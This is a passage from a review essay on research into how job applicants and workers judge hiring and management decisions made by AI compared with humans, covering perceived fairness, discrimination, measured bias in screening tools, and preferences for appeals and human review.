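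The choice of questions can't explain Choung and colleagues' results, because their participants rated AI higher on trust and competence as well as fairness. Those participants were probably judging a stranger's application, which remains a plausible reason for the results. Chance variation between studies is another, since Moritz and colleagues found that the effects differ widely. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to describe the same rejection to everyone and randomly assign half of them to be the applicant.

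## Beliefs about human bias and machine bias

Most of the people in Bedemariam's experiment who wanted AI to evaluate them wrote about human bias. Other people worry about biased software. When a vignette mentions only that "an algorithm" or "a manager" decided, readers make their own assumptions about bias, so two people could disagree about the fairness of the same rejection because they assume different biases. Researchers have tried to change these assumptions in different ways. Choi and Chao reminded people that algorithms can copy managers' biases, but the effect was small enough to be due to chance.

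### Thinking about one decider changes the view of the other

People may worry about discrimination by AI partly because nobody has asked them to think about discrimination by humans. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a 2026 experiment that tested this. Florian Stoeckel and three co-authors asked 11,000 people in eight European countries how likely they thought they were to face discrimination from AI and from human recruiters in hiring for public-sector jobs. The researchers varied only the order of the two questions, which they chose at random. The polling company YouGov recruited samples designed to resemble national populations.

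According to the University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*, people worried more about human recruiters if they had just thought about AI, and less about AI if they had just thought about human recruiters. Either way, the comparison moved people toward AI. Stoeckel attributes this to people paying closer attention to the shortcomings of human decisions once AI is a possible alternative.

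The shifts that Stoeckel found could also occur without anyone reflecting on human bias, because people often stay close to an answer they have just given. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rate the risk from AI at 6 out of 10 when asked about AI first, and the risk from recruiters at 4 when asked about recruiters first. Someone who has just said 4 for recruiters might then say 5 for AI, and someone who has just said 6 for AI might then say 5 for recruiters. This would produce both shifts. The University of Exeter reports neither the average ratings nor the size of the shifts, so it is hard to rule out this explanation or to know whether the shifts are large enough to matter to an applicant.

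In most other experiments, each person reads about only one decider, which is like answering only the first of Stoeckel's questions. If fairness ratings shift in the same way, these experiments make AI look worse than it would to someone comparing it with a recruiter. That person might still not choose AI. Claudy and colleagues' participants compared the two side by side and rated the AI as more impartial, but most chose the HR manager.

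Stoeckel also warns that anyone who wants the public to accept AI could emphasize the failings of human recruiters instead of showing that a particular system is fair. This would improve people's view of the AI even if it remained just as biased.

### An algorithm that leads to more diverse hiring

*Knowing How Personnel Selection Algorithms Compare With Human Recruiters* (Arnestad, Bigman and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 1,382 participants in total were told how a hiring algorithm's results compared with those of human recruiters. Participants who learned that the algorithm led employers to hire more women or racial minorities rated its ability, benevolence and integrity higher, and were more willing to adopt it and follow its recommendations. When participants were told that the algorithm reduced the number of women and minorities hired, these effects reversed.

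The higher ratings for ability are interesting because the number of women an employer hires doesn't show how well they do the job. Arnestad and colleagues think people take the comparison as a sign that the algorithm is fair and, from that one sign, form a good opinion of it generally. Choi and Chao explain acceptance of bad news from AI similarly, but with the AI's lack of emotion as the sign of fairness.

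An algorithm that hires more women may still be biased. It could be correcting for recruiters' prejudice, favoring women, or giving weight to a qualification that women in this applicant pool more often have. On average, participants seem to have favored the first explanation. Willingness to adopt an algorithm is also more relevant to employers than to applicants. Rejected men may not think better of an algorithm for hiring more women, and rejected women may wonder why it did not help them.

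Specific results seem to persuade people more than general assurances do. When Piercy and Baumler told applicants that an algorithm was known not to be biased, the applicants rated its decision as less fair. An employer can make that claim about any system, but a comparison with its own recruiters could turn out to be wrong.

### People who have experienced discrimination

Applicants who know little about an employer may expect it to treat them as other employers have. Someone who has lost a promotion to prejudice would then expect less fair treatment from a human recruiter, and might object less to an algorithm.

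Koch-Bayram, Kaibel and colleagues (2023), in *&lt;/Click to begin your digital interview&gt;*, tested this in two experiments. Participants believed they were trying out an established company's hiring process. They answered three typical interview questions on camera, although the recordings never left their computers. An email then told them whether an algorithm or a person would evaluate their answers and decide if they became finalists. They rated the process before hearing any result.

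The first experiment had 209 American job seekers and the second had 302 people in Britain. Koch-Bayram and colleagues also asked about discrimination at work, using general statements in the first experiment and a list of five specific kinds of unfair treatment in the second. The table shows fairness ratings from 1 to 5. "Little" and "much" discrimination mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

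| | American job seekers | British participants |
|---|---|---|
| Human evaluator | 3.56 | 3.61 |
| Algorithm | 3.25 | 3.08 |
| Algorithm minus human, little discrimination | −0.65 | −0.78 |
| Algorithm minus human, much discrimination | 0.01 | −0.24 |

On average, people rated the algorithm as less fair than the human decision-maker in both experiments (*d* = 0.30 and 0.58). Among people who had experienced much discrimination, the ratings were about equal in the first experiment, and the remaining gap in the second could be due to chance. Ratings of the company's attractiveness as an employer followed the same pattern.

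These results show less aversion to algorithms, but not a preference for them. In the British experiment, the estimated gap closes only for people who have experienced more than four of the five listed kinds of unfair treatment, and the average participant had experienced about two.

About seven-tenths of the narrowing came from people expecting less of a human, rather than more of a machine. In the American experiment, each extra point on the discrimination scale lowered the human evaluator's fairness rating by 0.22 and raised the algorithm's by 0.09. In the British one, each extra kind of unfair treatment lowered the human's rating by 0.14 and raised the algorithm's by 0.05. This pattern also helps address the concern that people who report discrimination, which can't be randomly assigned, may be more suspicious of employers in general. General suspicion should have lowered both ratings,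 but only the human's fell.

In the British experiment, Koch-Bayram and colleagues also told half of the participants that the company had chosen its evaluator, human or algorithm, because it "prevents biases and prejudices". This statement had no clear effect on fairness ratings, even among people who had experienced discrimination and might be expected to care most. The result is milder than Piercy and Baumler's, but equally discouraging for employers who hope to reassure applicants with such a statement.

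Koch-Bayram and colleagues found no sign that gender or ethnic background changed reactions to the algorithm. This may not contradict Bedemariam's finding that the low ratings for rejection by AI came from Black applicants, because Koch-Bayram and colleagues combined all non-white participants into one group, and their two samples included only about 25 and 41 Black people. Their participants also hadn't been turned down, and someone who expects prejudice from recruiters might welcome an algorithm until it rejects them.

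Pethig and Kroenung (2022), in *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?*, similarly argue that women often experience discrimination in human decisions and may turn to algorithms in the hope of a neutral evaluation. Moritz counts their three studies (1,107 participants) among the research showing that past discrimination reduces algorithm aversion, but criticizes the use of gender as a stand-in for having experienced discrimination. Koch-Bayram and colleagues' results support this criticism, since people's past experiences mattered and their gender did not.

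### Discrimination by a manager and by an algorithm

Moritz and Wehner (2026) extended the question from hiring to management in *Justice Evaluations of Algorithmic Management*. In the first of their three experiments, 82 Germans imagined receiving feedback from a manager or an algorithm in an annual performance review. They rated the algorithm as much less just than the manager, but the difference was smaller among people who had experienced discrimination by a supervisor. This matches Koch-Bayram and colleagues' result on hiring.

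In the second experiment, 83 gig workers, who often take instructions from software, did the same task and reported whether an algorithm had ever discriminated against them. Those who reported discrimination judged the algorithm in the task no more harshly than the others did. Moritz infers that people process discrimination by humans and by algorithms differently. That may be true, but the evidence is weak because an experiment with 83 people could easily miss a moderate difference between the two groups.

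The third experiment is more informative because the researchers randomly assigned who would read about discrimination. They asked 216 American workers to imagine a job in which either a manager or an algorithm gave them tasks and feedback. Half also read about a report showing that certain demographic groups got more prestigious assignments. In the scenario, these participants kept getting less challenging tasks despite an excellent record, which matched the pattern in the report.

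Learning about the discrimination lowered the manager's rating for procedural justice by 1.73 points on a scale from 1 to 7, but the algorithm's by only 0.21. The table below, based on Moritz's estimates, shows the algorithm's rating minus the manager's, so a negative number means that people rated the algorithm as less just.

| What people rated | No discrimination | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
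| Procedure | −0.92 | +0.60 |
| Explanations and information | −0.67 | +0.31 |
| Respectful treatment | −0.37 | +0.21 |

In Moritz and Wehner's third experiment, workers who read nothing about discrimination preferred the manager to the algorithm on all three measures. Those who read about discrimination preferred the algorithm, although the reported standard errors suggest that only its lead on procedure is unlikely to be due to chance. Moritz and Wehner summarize their three experiments as showing that people consider algorithmic management less just, but in the third this is true only of the workers who read nothing about discrimination. Averaged over all workers in that experiment, the algorithm and the manager scored almost the same.

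The pattern also resembles Choi and Chao's results for disputes and bonuses, perhaps because their participants suspected favoritism without the prompting that Moritz and Wehner wrote into the scenario. An applicant with no reason to suspect the recruiter of prejudice would be closer to the column without discrimination, where the human does better.

### Identical errors, different ratings

Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, found nearly the reverse. Their 179 participants on Mechanical Turk all saw the same predictions about whether ten loan applicants would repay. Half thought a credit analyst had made the predictions, and half thought a statistical model had. After each one, participants learned whether the applicant had repaid and rated the prediction.

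Four of the ten predictions were wrong, all because the assessor expected a good borrower to default. These errors affected two men and two women in the unbiased version, but four women in the biased version, so there the assessor predicted that every woman on the list would default. Participants saw the cases one at a time.

At the end, participants rated the model lower than the analyst for accuracy (*d* = 0.27), fairness (0.33), how well they understood the predictions (0.41) and whether their bank should use it (0.53). The information was the same except for the words "credit analyst" and "statistical model". Ratings of the two were about the same until the first error, after which the model's fell more. This fits Jones-Jang and Park's argument that people expect machines not to make mistakes.

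Mok and colleagues also conclude that people judge an algorithm more harshly than a human for biased errors. In the biased version, the model's fairness rating fell further than the analyst's after the first error (*d* = 0.43), but the difference was not significant in the unbiased version. In the final ratings, an analyst who wrongly rejected only women scored about the same as a model whose errors were spread evenly between the sexes.

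The evidence that bias caused the wider gap is weaker than it looks. After the first error, a participant in the biased version had seen only one woman wrongly assessed, which is too few to show a pattern. The model also fell further behind the analyst in the unbiased version, by a *d* of up to 0.35 on some measures. With roughly 45 people in each group, it would be hard to distinguish this change from the one in the biased version. The overall preference for the analyst is better established than the extra penalty for bias.

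Among participants whose comments the researchers could classify, 24% of those who saw the model complained of unfairness, compared with 9% of those who saw the analyst. Two people who saw the analyst reject only women praised the analyst as fair. Perhaps people notice a pattern more quickly in a model's decisions because they expect a model to follow rules, whereas they can imagine that an analyst had a different reason for each decision.

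### Less outrage, but perhaps not less blame

Other research suggests that people are more forgiving of biased algorithms than of biased humans. Moritz cites Bigman and colleagues (2023), who argue that discrimination by an algorithm causes less moral outrage because people are less likely to attribute it to a prejudiced motive. Moritz also cites Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021), who propose that people see algorithms as applying rules without regard to individual characteristics. People may therefore expect algorithms to be less biased than humans.

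Bonezzi and Ostinelli's explanation relies on the same belief as uniqueness neglect, that machines can't recognize individuals. Such a machine presumably can't single anyone out for being a woman or an immigrant. This belief could make an AI rejection seem unfair to an applicant who hopes to stand out, but reassuring to one who fears discrimination.

This may be compatible with Mok and colleagues' results because the researchers asked about different things. People feel outrage at someone they can blame, and a statistical model is hard to blame. They can judge a prediction unfair or inaccurate, or a model useless, without being angry. Someone could therefore feel less outraged by a biased algorithm than by a sexist analyst and still be less willing to let the algorithm make decisions.

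How people learn about the bias probably matters too. Moritz and Wehner told participants about it in a report, so participants were equally aware of it whether the manager or the algorithm was biased. Mok and colleagues left participants to find it in the predictions, and more of them complained about it when they thought a model was responsible. People may notice bias in a model more readily but condemn it less once they know about it. This is only a guess, since none of these experiments tested both steps together. The studies also differed in that Moritz and Wehner's participants imagined being the victims, while Mok and colleagues' were observers.

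Less outrage at the algorithm also does not necessarily mean less blame for the organization that uses it. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* reports a preregistered experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands. The results suggest that citizens do not hold public organizations less responsible when an algorithm discriminates than when a human does. Citizens may expect more of public bodies than of private employers, but an employer should probably not count on avoiding blame for a biased rejection by pointing to its software.

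The source of an algorithm's bias may also matter. *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi, 2026) distinguishes training data that leave out some groups from rules that use a proxy, a harmless-looking fact that stands in for something like race or gender. Members of protected groups respond differently to the two. Most vignettes don't specify the source, so "the algorithm was biased" probably means different things to different readers.

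### Are the beliefs accurate?

People tend to think that human recruiters are prejudiced and that software treats everyone alike. The evidence supports the first belief better than the second. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* reviews studies in which recruiters received identical résumés with different names and preferred men's names to women's and white-sounding names to African-American ones.

A study by Mesut Kaya and Toine Bogers is one of the few to compare human, AI and combined screening on the same platform, Denmark's largest job portal, Jobindex. Jobindex's recruiters search a database of over 180,000 résumés and contact suitable people about a vacancy. Since 2023, they have first seen a list of 100 candidates recommended by an AI system, which they can use or skip. Kaya and Bogers analyzed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months.

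The fairness measure was the share of women in the database who were selected, divided by the share of men who were selected. A ratio of 1 means that women and men had equal chances of being selected, and 0.8 means that a woman's chance was 80% of a man's.

| Who selected the candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| AI alone, taking its top recommendations | 0.70 |
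| Recruiters who used the list and then searched | 0.85 |

The AI was the least fair to women, and recruiters who used it were the fairest. Their selections from the AI's list were fairer than the list itself (0.79), and their own searches afterward were fairer still (0.88). Kaya and Bogers suggest that seeing the list influenced the later searches. But recruiters chose when to use the AI, and they may have skipped it for vacancies that were harder to fill or in industries with fewer women, which could explain the small difference between 0.81 and 0.85.

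The comparison between the AI and the recruiters has a similar weakness, but the difference is larger. The ratio also compares women and men in the whole database, not just those suited to each job. It therefore shows that women got fewer contacts, but it doesn't show that recruiters or the AI passed over better-qualified women.

The bias is hard to attribute to anyone's feelings about women, because Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from its recruiters, and the recommendation system matches the text of résumés and job advertisements. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the system learned its bias from the period when recruiters could still see names and photos. If so, a system without emotions can still reproduce the results of people's prejudices, contrary to the reasoning that Choi and Chao attribute to people. The system was not retrained during the study, so newer systems might do better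 or worse.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* describes a much larger US study of 4 million applications from 3.4 million people to 150 employers, all screened by one company's AI. The researchers used the four-fifths rule, a US employment regulators' guideline that flags a job when one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. They found that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied to jobs where the AI's recommendations failed this test for their group.

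The problem disappeared when the researchers pooled all the jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), the paper on the study, reports that every racial group's overall rate was above 80% of the white rate. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants apply for warehouse jobs, and the AI recommends 60 Black and 45 white applicants. Another 100 of each apply for finance jobs, and it recommends 20 Black and 40 white applicants. The Black applicants' finance rate is half the white rate, but overall the AI recommends 80 Black and 85 white applicants, a ratio of 0.94. An employer or vendor that reports only the pooled ratio can truthfully say that its system passes the 80% threshold.

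The Stanford study didn't compare the AI with human recruiters, so we can't tell whether people would have treated the same applicants more fairly. Failing the four-fifths test also doesn't prove that the rejected applicants were as qualified as the others. But it shows that an applicant who believes software treats everyone alike could be wrong about the job they applied for.

Adding a human reviewer does not reliably remove AI bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations using simulated AI that favored candidates of some races. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often without AI or with neutral AI, but with severely biased AI they chose the candidates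 it favored about 90% of the time.

This is less hopeful than the result from Jobindex, where recruiters partly corrected the AI. The Jobindex recruiters were professionals who could ignore the list and search for themselves, and the bias in their list was milder. Wilson and colleagues' participants also had no bias of their own, at least on average, so the AI could only make them more biased. In real hiring, the result probably depends on whether the person or the software is more biased, and on how free the person feels to disagree.

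Even the belief that software is consistent is doubtful. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, a July 2026 investigation, tested two AI recruitment platforms and found that the same algorithm gave identical résumés different scores on different attempts. It also scored generic AI-written résumés above human-written ones, even when the AI-written ones lacked obvious information. Two platforms are too few to represent the industry. But while an applicant may find a machine's rejection easier to accept because another recruiter might have accepted them, the same machine might also have accepted them on another attempt.

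## How the kind of job and judgment changes the comparison

When people learn that AI made a decision about someone, they consider possible bias, but also whether a machine can do the task at all. A person who is happy to let software check that applicants hold a driving license may not want it to judge their leadership. Experiments on AI at work could therefore disagree partly because they gave the AI different tasks.

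### Mechanical tasks and human tasks

This idea comes mainly from Lee (2018), *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*. In September 2016, Lee had 228 US Mechanical Turk workers each read about one of four work decisions, made by either a manager or an algorithm. Two required what Lee called mechanical skills, such as processing data, and two required human skills, such as subjective judgment. In the hiring scenario, a man named Alex applies for an engineering job, and the manager or algorithm reviews thousands of applicants and picks the best for interviews. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair this was to Alex and how much they trusted the manager or algorithm to make good decisions.

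| Decision | Skills | Fairness: manager | Fairness: algorithm | Trust: manager | Trust: algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning machine checks in a factory | Mechanical | 6.21 | 5.90 | 5.33 | 5.52 |
| Scheduling shifts in a café | Mechanical | 3.96 | 3.61 | 3.66 | 3.29 |
| Choosing applicants to interview | Human | 5.78 | 4.20 | 5.37 | 3.55 |
| Evaluating call-center staff from recordings | Human | 6.11 | 3.39 | 5.00 | 2.48 |

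The manager and the algorithm scored about the same on the mechanical tasks, but the algorithm scored much lower on the human tasks. Lee's test statistic for fairness in the hiring scenario implies a *d* of about 1.2, more than four times the average in Moritz and colleagues' meta-analysis.

Lee had predicted the opposite for fairness, reasoning that human tasks leave more room for human bias and so people would see an unbiased algorithm as fairer. Choi and Chao's participants seem to have reasoned this way about bad news, but few of Lee's did. About half of those who read about the hiring algorithm thought it was unfair, mostly because they expected it to lack intuition, match keywords or miss qualities that are hard to measure. One wrote that Alex "would feel like a machine being chosen by a machine."

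Lee found no reliable difference between the manager and the algorithm for mechanical tasks, which doesn't show that people like algorithms for those tasks. Fewer than 30 people read each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. In the factory scenario, the data are consistent with anything from a 0.9-point lead for the manager to a 0.3-point lead for the algorithm.

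The tasks differed in more than the skills they required. The hiring and call-center scenarios involved judging a person, while the factory and café scenarios involved assigning work. Participants may have objected to a machine judging people, regardless of the skills involved. Lee acknowledges that using realistic scenarios made it impossible to control every difference between them.

Participants were also observers who never learned whether Alex got an interview, so the results provide little evidence about rejection. Lee suggested, however, that people might find an unwelcome hiring decision fairer if it came from a computer.

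The ratings reflect what people in 2016 thought algorithms could do. In a pilot, Lee asked 21 people who would do each task better, from 1 (algorithms) to 3 (managers). Hiring averaged 2.5, so people leaned toward managers, but less strongly than they did for evaluating calls (2.9). Lee expected such views to change, as they had for speech recognition, and thought that once algorithms judged applications as well as people do, it might stop mattering which of them decided. But Lee warned that people might still find being evaluated by machines demeaning, however well the machines performed.

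### Two conditions for preferring AI

A much larger analysis helps to separate these possibilities. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. The studies compared AI with humans in 93 contexts, including medicine, finance, news and hiring. Qin and colleagues argue that people prefer AI only when two conditions hold:

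- They think AI is more capable than humans at the task.
- They don't think the task requires treating someone as an individual.

People preferred AI when both conditions held (*d* = 0.27, 95% interval 0.17 to 0.37) and preferred humans otherwise (*d* = −0.50, 95% interval −0.63 to −0.37). In skin cancer, for example, only the first condition holds. According to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), patients often prefer a human doctor even when AI is more accurate, because they want someone to understand their circumstances.

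Coders, not the studies' participants, rated each context on capability and personalization, and Qin and colleagues then sorted the contexts by those ratings, as MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* explains. A coder who dislikes the idea of AI interviews might also rate AI as bad at interviewing, in which case the rating would partly measure the preference it is supposed to explain. The studies on Qin and colleagues' list date back to 2000, so the coders were probably rating some contexts by what AI could do two decades later.

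The paper's supplement gives an average for each combination of conditions. The averages below come from dividing the contexts at the median ratings for capability and personalization, so they differ slightly from the main result.

| AI's perceived capability | Need for personal treatment | Average *d* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Lower | 0.20 (0.09 to 0.30) |
| Lower | Lower | −0.70 (−0.99 to −0.41) |
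| Higher | Higher | −0.36 (−0.53 to −0.20) |
| Lower | Higher | −0.40 (−0.59 to −0.22) |

In impersonal contexts, capability made a large difference. People clearly preferred humans when AI was less capable and modestly preferred AI when it was more capable. In personal contexts, capability made almost no difference (−0.36 against −0.40). The pattern held when Qin and colleagues removed outliers and when they kept only the better-quality studies. This fits Lee's warning better than Lee's hope. If applicants see hiring as personal, making AI better at it may not win them over.

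The analysis also suggests that dividing tasks into mechanical and human ones is too simple. Qin and colleagues had 13 coders rate how much logical reasoning and emotion each context involved, but these ratings did not identify the contexts in which people preferred AI. People may want a person to do a task even if it is logical and unemotional.

Even when both conditions hold, people may not prefer AI. In the version above, Qin and colleagues expect four in five new studies of such contexts to find a *d* between −0.26 and 0.66, so a fair number would find that people prefer the human.

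Hiring is hard to place in this scheme. The supplement lists the hiring studies, including Lee's and Newman and colleagues', but doesn't give the coders' ratings for each task. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) lists job interviews, therapy and medical diagnosis as contexts where people resist AI, and fraud detection and sorting large datasets as contexts where they favor it. Résumé screening could belong in either group. MIT Sloan points out that a recruiter may see ranking résumés as impersonal work that AI does better, while the applicants see it as very personal. A single rating for each context can't capture that disagreement.

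### Applying the conditions to three hiring decisions

Suppose a hospital receives 5,000 applications for nursing jobs and has to set aside those without a valid license. Software can do this in minutes, and the check is the same for every applicant. Both conditions seem to hold, so people should slightly prefer AI. None of the hiring experiments described so far tested this kind of screening. In Lavanchy and colleagues' Study 1, the program chose whom to interview from whole résumés, which requires much more judgment than checking a license.

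The prediction also depends on the filter working. Wang and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of executives in the US, Britain and Germany, in which 88% agreed that qualified candidates are screened out because their résumés don't match the job description exactly. A nurse whose license comes from another country might not see the check as impersonal.

By the final interview, an employer is often choosing between people who could all do the job, and the differences between them are hard to quantify. At this stage, the framework predicts that applicants will prefer a human judge even if they believe AI is a good one. Studies of interviews in general find that people react worse to AI on average, but that average doesn't separate final interviews from early ones. The large field experiment in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* doesn't settle the question either, because human recruiters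 judged the interviews.

A former chef who retrained as a paramedic might apply to manage construction projects and be rejected. The case for hiring this person depends on how the parts of the career fit together, and many people doubt that AI could recognize this. *Rejected by an AI?*, a study of applicants, lists uniqueness neglect and a perceived lack of intuition among the reasons for negative views of AI in hiring. The framework therefore predicts that people would clearly prefer a human decision-maker. The evidence is indirect, because Lavanchy and colleagues measured beliefs about uniqueness without varying how unusual the applicant was.

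There is also reason to doubt the prediction, because recruiters can be conventional too. Someone they have often rejected for an unusual résumé may not expect much from another recruiter. Similarly, Koch-Bayram and colleagues found that people who had experienced discrimination gave the human evaluator lower ratings.

The two conditions also don't account for rejection, because they describe only the task. They predict the same preference whether or not the former chef gets the job. In several of the experiments on job and workplace decisions, the gap between AI and human ratings appeared to change with the outcome, although the direction of the change differed between experiments. The framework may explain why people resist AI in hiring, but it can't explain why the direction differed.

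### Differences between hiring stages and countries

Moritz and colleagues found almost no difference between reactions to AI in résumé screening and in interviews, even though screening is more mechanical. Reactions were about as negative for career development, such as decisions about promotion (an average correlation of −0.18). The researchers suggest that tasks within HR may be too similar to produce different reactions. Applicants may also see every stage as personal, since each one can end their chances.

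Reactions to the employer varied more, at −0.26 for interviews and −0.16 for screening, but this difference could be due to chance. Decision-makers don't seem to distinguish sharply between tasks either. *Blame the Machine?*, a 2022 experiment with 288 highly educated German residents, tested whether participants would rather use an algorithm to help dismiss staff than to help promote them. The type of decision had only a limited effect on their aversion to the algorithm.

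People can also disagree about how mechanical a task is, as they did in Esch and colleagues' experiment on allocating tasks and kindergarten places. Classifying hiring stages as mechanical or human in advance hides this disagreement.

Qin and colleagues found that the preference for AI was stronger in countries with low unemployment, while the preference for humans was stronger in countries with more education and internet use. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, told MIT that people who worry about being replaced by AI are less likely to embrace it. Job seekers might therefore be particularly wary, but a pattern across countries can't show that, because countries with low unemployment differ in many other ways and studies in different countries covered different tasks.

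For hiring and other HR decisions, Moritz and colleagues found no reliable country differences in reactions to the system, such as fairness and trust. Reactions to the employer did differ. They were negative in the US (−0.21) and Germany (−0.14) but slightly positive in India (0.13), although the Indian figure could be due to chance. In an earlier version of the analysis, Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues (2023) found that reactions varied between groups of countries with similar cultures.

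Few studies of public attitudes to AI compare countries directly. In the review by Biały and colleagues, only 10.4% of studies did so, while 28.3% covered the United States.

### Do views change as AI improves?

People seem more open to AI when they believe it performs better. A Harvard summary of research on automation reports that public support for automation rose from 30% to 58% of occupations when researchers described AI as clearly outperforming human workers. The lack of support for the other 42% suggests that some people object on principle. The question was also about AI doing a job, and people might accept an AI accountant but still not want AI to decide which accountants get hired.

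Reactions to AI have probably changed since Lee's experiment, but how much is unclear. In *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analyzed 440 effect sizes from two decades of experiments on consumers. They found a mild average preference for humans (*d* = −0.21) and described resistance to AI as "rapidly evolving" and often caused by how researchers study it. But consumers have less at stake than job applicants, so their views may change sooner.

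Qin and colleagues' analysis mostly describes reactions to AI from before ChatGPT, because the newest studies it includes are from 2022. Many of the objections that Lee recorded, such as that a program would only look for key phrases, are weaker now that AI interviewers can respond to what a candidate says, but the objection that no person looked at the application doesn't depend on how good the software is.

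The hiring experiments show no clear trend over time. Lavanchy and colleagues later found a wider gap than Lee did, while Choung and colleagues found the opposite preference. The wording and participants differed each time, so the years alone can't explain the different results. Lee's hiring scenario is only a few sentences long, and repeating it word for word would better measure how far opinion has moved.

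## Human involvement, explanations and the right to appeal

Some applicants object to AI screening because no person looks at their application, and better software wouldn't resolve that. Employers can address the objection and still use the software by having a recruiter make the final decision, letting rejected applicants ask a person to look again, or explaining why they chose someone else. Experiments that compare AI acting alone with a human acting alone can't show how much these measures would help.

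### Choosing between two hiring systems

Asked directly, most job seekers would probably say that they want an accurate system, a human decision, an explanation and an appeal. The conjoint experiment by Wang and colleagues made them give something up. The hiring systems that participants chose between differed in six features, which the researchers varied at random:

- **Who decides:** AI alone, a human choosing among applicants who pass an AI screen, or a human who receives suggestions from AI
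- **Errors:** the system wrongly rejects 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants
- **Explanation:** none, or a "meaningful explanation"
- **Opt-out:** whether applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start
- **Appeal:** whether a human reviews the application again after a rejection
- **Bias audit:** whether the system has an independent one

Because the features varied at random, systems with an appeal were otherwise the same, on average, as systems without one. Participants chose 57.9% of the systems with an appeal and 42.3% of those without, so offering an appeal raised a system's chance of being chosen by 0.156. The other effects can be interpreted the same way.

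| Change to the system | Increase in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 0.287 |
| 10% wrongful rejections instead of 30% | 0.285 |
| AI screens and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 0.257 |
| Appeal | 0.156 |
| Option of a human from the start | 0.129 |
| Explanation | 0.128 |
| Independent bias audit | 0.068 |

The effects in the first two rows are almost equal in size. Suppose one system lets AI decide alone and wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, while in the other a human decides after seeing AI suggestions and wrongly rejects 30%. If the effects simply add up, people would choose the human's system 0.5 + 0.287 − 0.285 = 50.2% of the time. If that system also came with an explanation, they would choose it about 63% of the time, even though it wrongly rejects three times as many qualified applicants.

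About 77% of participants chose systems with a human at a higher rate than systems without one, though eight choices per person is too few to measure each person's preference precisely. Three-quarters of participants said an AI had evaluated them before. Human involvement mattered almost as much to them (0.269) as to everyone else (0.282), so experience of AI hiring doesn't seem to have made people much more willing to accept systems without a human.

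### Why an appeal wasn't worth more when the AI made more mistakes

Applicants may value the right to appeal because it can correct mistakes. If so, they should value it more when the system makes more mistakes.

As a rough estimate, suppose job seekers expect an appeal to reverse half of all wrongful rejections. For every 100 qualified applicants, an appeal would then reverse 5 rejections at a 10% error rate and 15 at a 30% error rate. In the experiment, each percentage point of wrongful rejections lowered a system's chance of being chosen by about 0.014. Offering an appeal should therefore raise that chance by about 0.07 at the lower error rate and 0.21 at the higher one, a difference of 0.14.

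Wang and colleagues found an increase of 0.001 for the appeal. A small study could also produce a figure near zero by chance, so they ran an equivalence test that counted changes of up to 0.05 in either direction as negligible. The 90% confidence interval ran from −0.020 to 0.022, inside that range.

The 0.05 limit is a judgment call and arguably generous, since it is about a third of the appeal's total value, but the appeal also passed with a limit of 0.03. Even the top of the interval, 0.022, is what the arithmetic above would predict if people expected appeals to reverse only about 8% of wrongful rejections. On those assumptions, correcting mistakes accounts for at most about 0.03 of the appeal's value, even when the system errs most.

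People also valued the opt-out and the bias audit about as much when the system made more errors, but they valued human involvement slightly less, even though there was more for a human to correct. Its value fell from 0.285 when the system wrongly rejected 10% to 0.239 when it wrongly rejected 30%. That drop is not significant in an alternative statistical model, and Wang and colleagues sensibly don't make much of it.

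Their preferred explanation is that people value a fair procedure partly for its own sake. An employer that offers an appeal treats the applicant as someone who deserves a hearing. Psychologists had earlier found that people thought a decision was fairer when they could give their opinion, even too late to change anything. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even by amounts too small to improve them much.

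Wang and colleagues mention two less flattering explanations that they can't rule out. Applicants may doubt that a company whose system wrongly rejects 30% of good candidates would handle appeals any better. They may also take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is more accurate than the stated error rate suggests.

Participants may also have added up attractive features without imagining how they would work together. They valued the option of a human evaluation from the start equally whether AI decided alone or a human already made the decision, though it should be much less useful in the second case. They also preferred "AI suggests" to "AI screens" by the same small margin at every error rate. A person would see the applications that the AI wanted to reject only under "AI suggests", so someone thinking hard about wrongful rejections should care more about the difference as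 those rejections become more common.

### Limits of the hypothetical choice

Every system included some AI. The opt-out comes closest to a human-only process, but participants learned nothing about how accurate the human would be. They also couldn't refuse both systems.

Participants also gave up nothing to get these features, whereas a real appeal takes time, may annoy the employer and usually comes after the company has interviewed someone else. They learned only that human review was available, and a real review might be careful or might last ten seconds.

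The experiment's biggest limitation as evidence about job rejection is that participants weren't responding to a real rejection. Wang and colleagues cite older research showing that procedures matter most to people who get bad results. Someone who has just been turned down for a job they wanted may care far more about an appeal than someone comparing two columns of features for a small payment. The experiment is good evidence about which rules job seekers would choose in advance, but it doesn't show which ones would make a rejection easier to accept.

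### How much does the human have to do?

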